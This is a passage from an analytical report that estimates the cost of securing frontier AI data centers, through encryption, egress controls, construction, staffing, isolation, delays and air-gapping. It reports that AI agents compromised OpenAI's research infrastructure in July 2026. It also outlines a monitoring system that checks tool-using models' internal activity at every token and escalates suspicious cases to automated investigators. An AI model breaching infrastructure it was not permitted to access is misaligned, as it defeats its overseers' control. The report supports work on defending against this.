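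In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the security consultancy Gladstone AI considered a secret-level national effort to build superintelligence. They started with the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on ordinary infrastructure that year, and wrote that security, control and governance would make a national project cost significantly more. They interviewed over 100 specialists but did not itemize the additional cost.

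Their examples of individual measures are more informative. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center, and the site's security lead expected repairs to take at least six months. Preventing the attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, roughly 0.02% of the data center's cost. Protecting against electromagnetic leaks would be far more expensive, because builders would have to separate the servers from the building's walls and redesign the campus around the gap.

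Some necessary products have no price because they do not exist. *Implications of the AI security gap* cites RAND's call for a specialized security module that would hold a model's weights and let other machines use them only through a narrow interface. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible areas of work. Respondents ranked a tamper-proof module of this kind eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. The six areas they ranked highest for cost-effectiveness were all guidance, testing, planning or information sharing, rather than new hardware or buildings.

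Those rankings compare the value of further work across the whole field, so a measure that ranks high for cost-effectiveness is not necessarily cheap for one developer. Three of the authors also have a stake in the results because they work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and better specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness.

After AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI tightened isolation and expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, one of the few figures a developer has published about its own systems. The monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more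 compute. It is mainly meant to catch misbehaving models, but it also looks for data theft. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure for either.

### Building an estimate line by line

A more complete estimate has to combine evidence of very different quality. The table applies to a secured 1-gigawatt site with about 500,000 GPUs and uses Epoch AI's $8.5 billion as the baseline. Figures marked "measured" come from tests on real hardware, those marked "priced" come from published prices, and those marked "assumed" rest mainly on an example or a guess.

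| Line | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, loss of output | 3% (measured) | 10% (measured) | 20% (measured) |
| Egress controls, loss of output | 0.5% (assumed) | 4% (assumed) | 7% (assumed) |
| Construction, added cost | 1% (priced) | 3% (assumed) | 9% (assumed) |
| Security staff, added cost | 0.3% (assumed) | 1.5% (assumed) | 6% (assumed) |
| Isolation, added cost | 2% (assumed) | 4% (priced) | 15% (priced) |
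| Idle capacity, relative utilization | 0.99 (assumed) | 0.95 (assumed) | 0.77 (assumed) |

The encryption figures are for well-tuned inference, well-tuned training and training with standard software. All come from servers with eight GPUs, so applying them to 500,000 GPUs assumes they hold at that scale. Encrypting traffic between servers could add considerably more overhead.

For egress controls, the low case uses ordinary compression and rechecks about 1% of the model's answers. The middle case adds a small compression model inside the secure area, and the high case also charges the developer for a second copy of that compression model outside the area. A sealed training cluster would stay near the low case because it has no customers' answers to compress.

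The low case for construction uses Guidepost's figure of 5% of building costs. The middle case adds secure rooms at $1,000 per square foot and $200,000 of shielding for each of about 6,900 racks. The rooms and shielding together cost about $2.1 billion to build, or 3% of the site's annual cost if they last as long as the building. The high case doubles the price of the shell and allows $400,000 of shielding per rack. Both shielding figures are guesses, and the real cost could easily fall outside this range.

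The staff line covers 100, 500 or 2,000 additional guards, escorts and reviewers at $250,000 each. The isolation line covers separate administration, duplicate networks and a smaller choice of suppliers. Its middle figure is the premium for GPU servers in AWS GovCloud, and its high figure is the premium in AWS's European Sovereign Cloud. Cloud prices may already include some of the construction and staff costs in the other lines, so the total would count those costs twice.

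The idle-capacity figures are those given earlier for a zone with one long training run, a zone that mixes inference with flexible work, and a zone that runs only inference.

### Low, middle and high cases

The three added costs sum to the price premium. The two losses of output multiply, because the GPUs can spend only their remaining capacity on compression and checks. In the middle case, useful output per busy hour is 0.90 × 0.96, or 0.864 of normal, so:

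cost multiplier = 1.085 / (0.864 × 0.95) = 1.32

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price premium | 3.3% | 8.5% | 30% |
| Throughput loss | 3.5% | 13.6% | 25.6% |
| Relative utilization | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Cost multiplier | 1.08 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
| Extra annual cost of the same work | $0.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $10.8 billion |

The middle case is a better planning figure than the low or high case, but it is not an average of observed sites, because no public record describes a frontier cluster with all of these measures. The high case requires everything to go badly at once, and a developer facing that bill would probably change the design, for example by moving flexible work into the secure zone.

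The rows below show which line matters most. Each starts from the middle multiplier of 1.32 and changes only one line to its low or high value.

| Line changed | Multiplier with low value | Multiplier with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | 1.27 | 1.63 |
| Encryption | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| Isolation | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Construction | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Egress controls | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Security staff | 1.31 | 1.38 |

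Idle capacity has the largest effect, though the evidence for it is some of the weakest. Encryption would matter just as much for a developer that used standard inference software and lost 27% of its throughput, as happened in one of Verma and Drean's tests. But a company with a multibillion-dollar computing bill can afford engineers to tune its software. It may have less control over when customers send requests, which affects how much capacity sits idle.

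Monitoring like OpenAI's would add to the cost. If half of the secured computing went to inference that needed monitoring, and monitoring added 20% to that half, the site would need about 10% more computing and the middle multiplier would rise from 1.32 to 1.45. A developer that already monitors its models for other reasons should count that cost in the baseline.

### The price of a year's delay

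Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt US data center $543 million, about 5.5% of its lifetime value. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a 1-gigawatt site would lose about $5.4 billion, roughly equal to two years of security overhead in the middle case.

At full capacity, a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The loss is much smaller because the site still earns money later. Developers also usually receive the chips near the end of construction, so when a site is late they have not yet paid for its most expensive equipment. If certification or a shielding problem delayed a site by a year after its chips were installed, the chips would lose a year of useful life. That could roughly double the loss, since chips and related equipment account for about $600 million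 of the site's annual cost.

How long SL5 would delay a developer is uncertain. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expected a top-priority effort with government help to take about 12 months to move from SL3 to SL5 for model weights. Anonymous polls at security workshops informed some of Dean's forecasts, and many respondents thought SL5 would take more than six months even with such help. A developer could keep using its existing data centers while it built the secure one, but this would leave its weights exposed for longer.

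A permanent loss of output can cost more than a delay. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, losing 1% of revenue lowers a site's value by about 1.7%. If the site could otherwise sell all its output, a 10% throughput loss would therefore lower its value by about 17%, three times as much as opening a year late. A developer that could cut encryption overhead from 10% to 3% by spending six more months on software should therefore consider waiting, at least for a site that will sell its output for many years.

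Governments could also offset some of the cost by making secure sites faster to build. The talk *Compute in America* proposes special compute zones, in which the government would speed up energy development for AI data centers and require adequate security in return. Saving a year would be worth about 3% of a site's revenue. That could pay for guards, secure rooms and some shielding, but not for the throughput lost in the middle case.

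### How much computing needs protection

If a developer moves only a share *h* of its work to hardened systems, its total bill rises by:

increase in total bill = *h* × (cost multiplier − 1)

| Share of work hardened | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13% |
| 30% | 2.4% | 9.7% | 38% |
| 100% | 8.1% | 32% | 127% |

In the middle case, a developer that spends $15 billion a year on computing would pay about $1.4 billion a year to harden 30% of it.

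The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets each company decide which models are dangerous or valuable enough to need SL5. Experiments outside the Weight Enclaves still run on the secured SL5 Network, so the hardened share of compute could be considerably larger than the share used for the protected model's own training and inference.

OpenAI has published some evidence on security overhead as a share of compute spending. On August 7, 2026, the company began requiring higher-security research environments for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that GPU use for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the following week. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

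The other models' 17.2% increase in GPU use replaced 85% of the 59.2% fall in Astra-class use, so they must have been using about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra-class work. Astra-class work had therefore been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI studied, and total GPU use fell by only about 2%. That supports a relative utilization near 0.98, better than the middle case, at least for research jobs that can easily replace one another.

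The result may not carry over to a physically separate enclave. Astra's GPUs were still part of a larger research system, so OpenAI could give them to other models. GPUs inside an enclave could run other work only if researchers had already brought that work inside. The week also followed a round of restrictions that had sharply reduced training, so the one-quarter figure may understate Astra's normal share. The reassigned GPUs were also not necessarily doing the most valuable work. Researchers who wanted to improve Astra had to wait while their hardware ran experiments on other models.

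The share would be much higher for a developer whose best model is also its most popular product. The developer would have to protect the GPUs that serve customers as well as those used for research, because protecting the model only during training would leave its weights exposed once the company began selling access to it.

### Keeping a model off the internet

A developer could give up a lot of revenue by air-gapping a model. At the revenue rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues use for new sites, 1 gigawatt could bring in about $24 billion in its first full year. That is almost three times the site's annual cost and nearly nine times the middle-case overhead.

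The net loss is that revenue minus the value of what the site does instead. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to become more valuable than sales. If it does, a company might use its best model only internally, to develop the next one, and sell access to an older model from less protected servers. It would lose the extra income from offering its best model but keep some of its customers.

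OpenAI's own use of AI shows the direction of this change but not yet its full value. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using over $7,000. If 1,000 researchers averaged $2,000 on each of 250 working days, they would use $500 million of inference a year, about 2% of the revenue a gigawatt could earn from customers. The comparison leaves out training and other experiments, and a research breakthrough could be worth far more than the price of the tokens used to produce it. Still, a developer would have to expect very large gains from internal research to take a gigawatt of computing off the market.

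A shorter period of isolation would cost less. A developer could keep a new model inside an air gap for its first few months, when theft would do the most damage, and then release it. This would delay revenue rather than eliminate it. The weights would still need strong protection on the public system, but the developer would have more time to prepare.

### Chip budgets and research speed

Chips cost so much that physical security adds relatively little to spending. In the middle case, construction, staff and isolation together add only 8.5%. But expensive chips also make every lost hour of computing expensive, and the losses from encryption, egress controls and idle capacity would by themselves raise the multiplier to 1.22. A developer that saved money on the secure building by accepting slower repairs or a less flexible layout could easily lose more than it saved.

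Others expect lost research speed to outweigh all of these costs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the first two security levels for research ideas impose little burden, while the top two are likely to reshape how an organization works. Researchers might have to work in isolated compartments, travel less and communicate under tight restrictions. Protecting ideas is likely to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, so a company that protected only its weights could avoid some of these restrictions.

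The size of this loss depends on whether slower researchers also delay results from the computing they direct. Suppose security makes 1,000 researchers 10% less productive. If each costs $1 million a year, the company loses $100 million of their work. If they direct $15 billion of computing and its results also arrive 10% more slowly, the loss is closer to $1.5 billion, about the same as the cost of hardening 30% of that computing in the middle case. Under these assumptions, a slowdown of more than about 10% would cost more than the hardening. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown, so neither side can settle the argument yet.

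Automation could change how much security restrictions slow research. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 agent-days for every day of human work. Agents inside a secure zone don't need to commute to it, wait for a clearance or leave the room to call a colleague, so some restrictions would slow them less than they would slow people. But agents also produce more code, so requiring people to review and approve it would become a worse bottleneck.

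Competition makes the loss of speed harder for one company to accept. Nevo argues that a developer that invests heavily in security is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not do the same. Harris and Harris reply that an American developer has no real lead to protect as long as foreign spies can steal its work. If a thief would otherwise copy a model soon after training, a slower but secure developer could stay further ahead than a fast one with weak security. The value of that protection depends on how likely theft is and how quickly a rival could use the stolen weights. Both are even harder to estimate than the cost of the secure data center.
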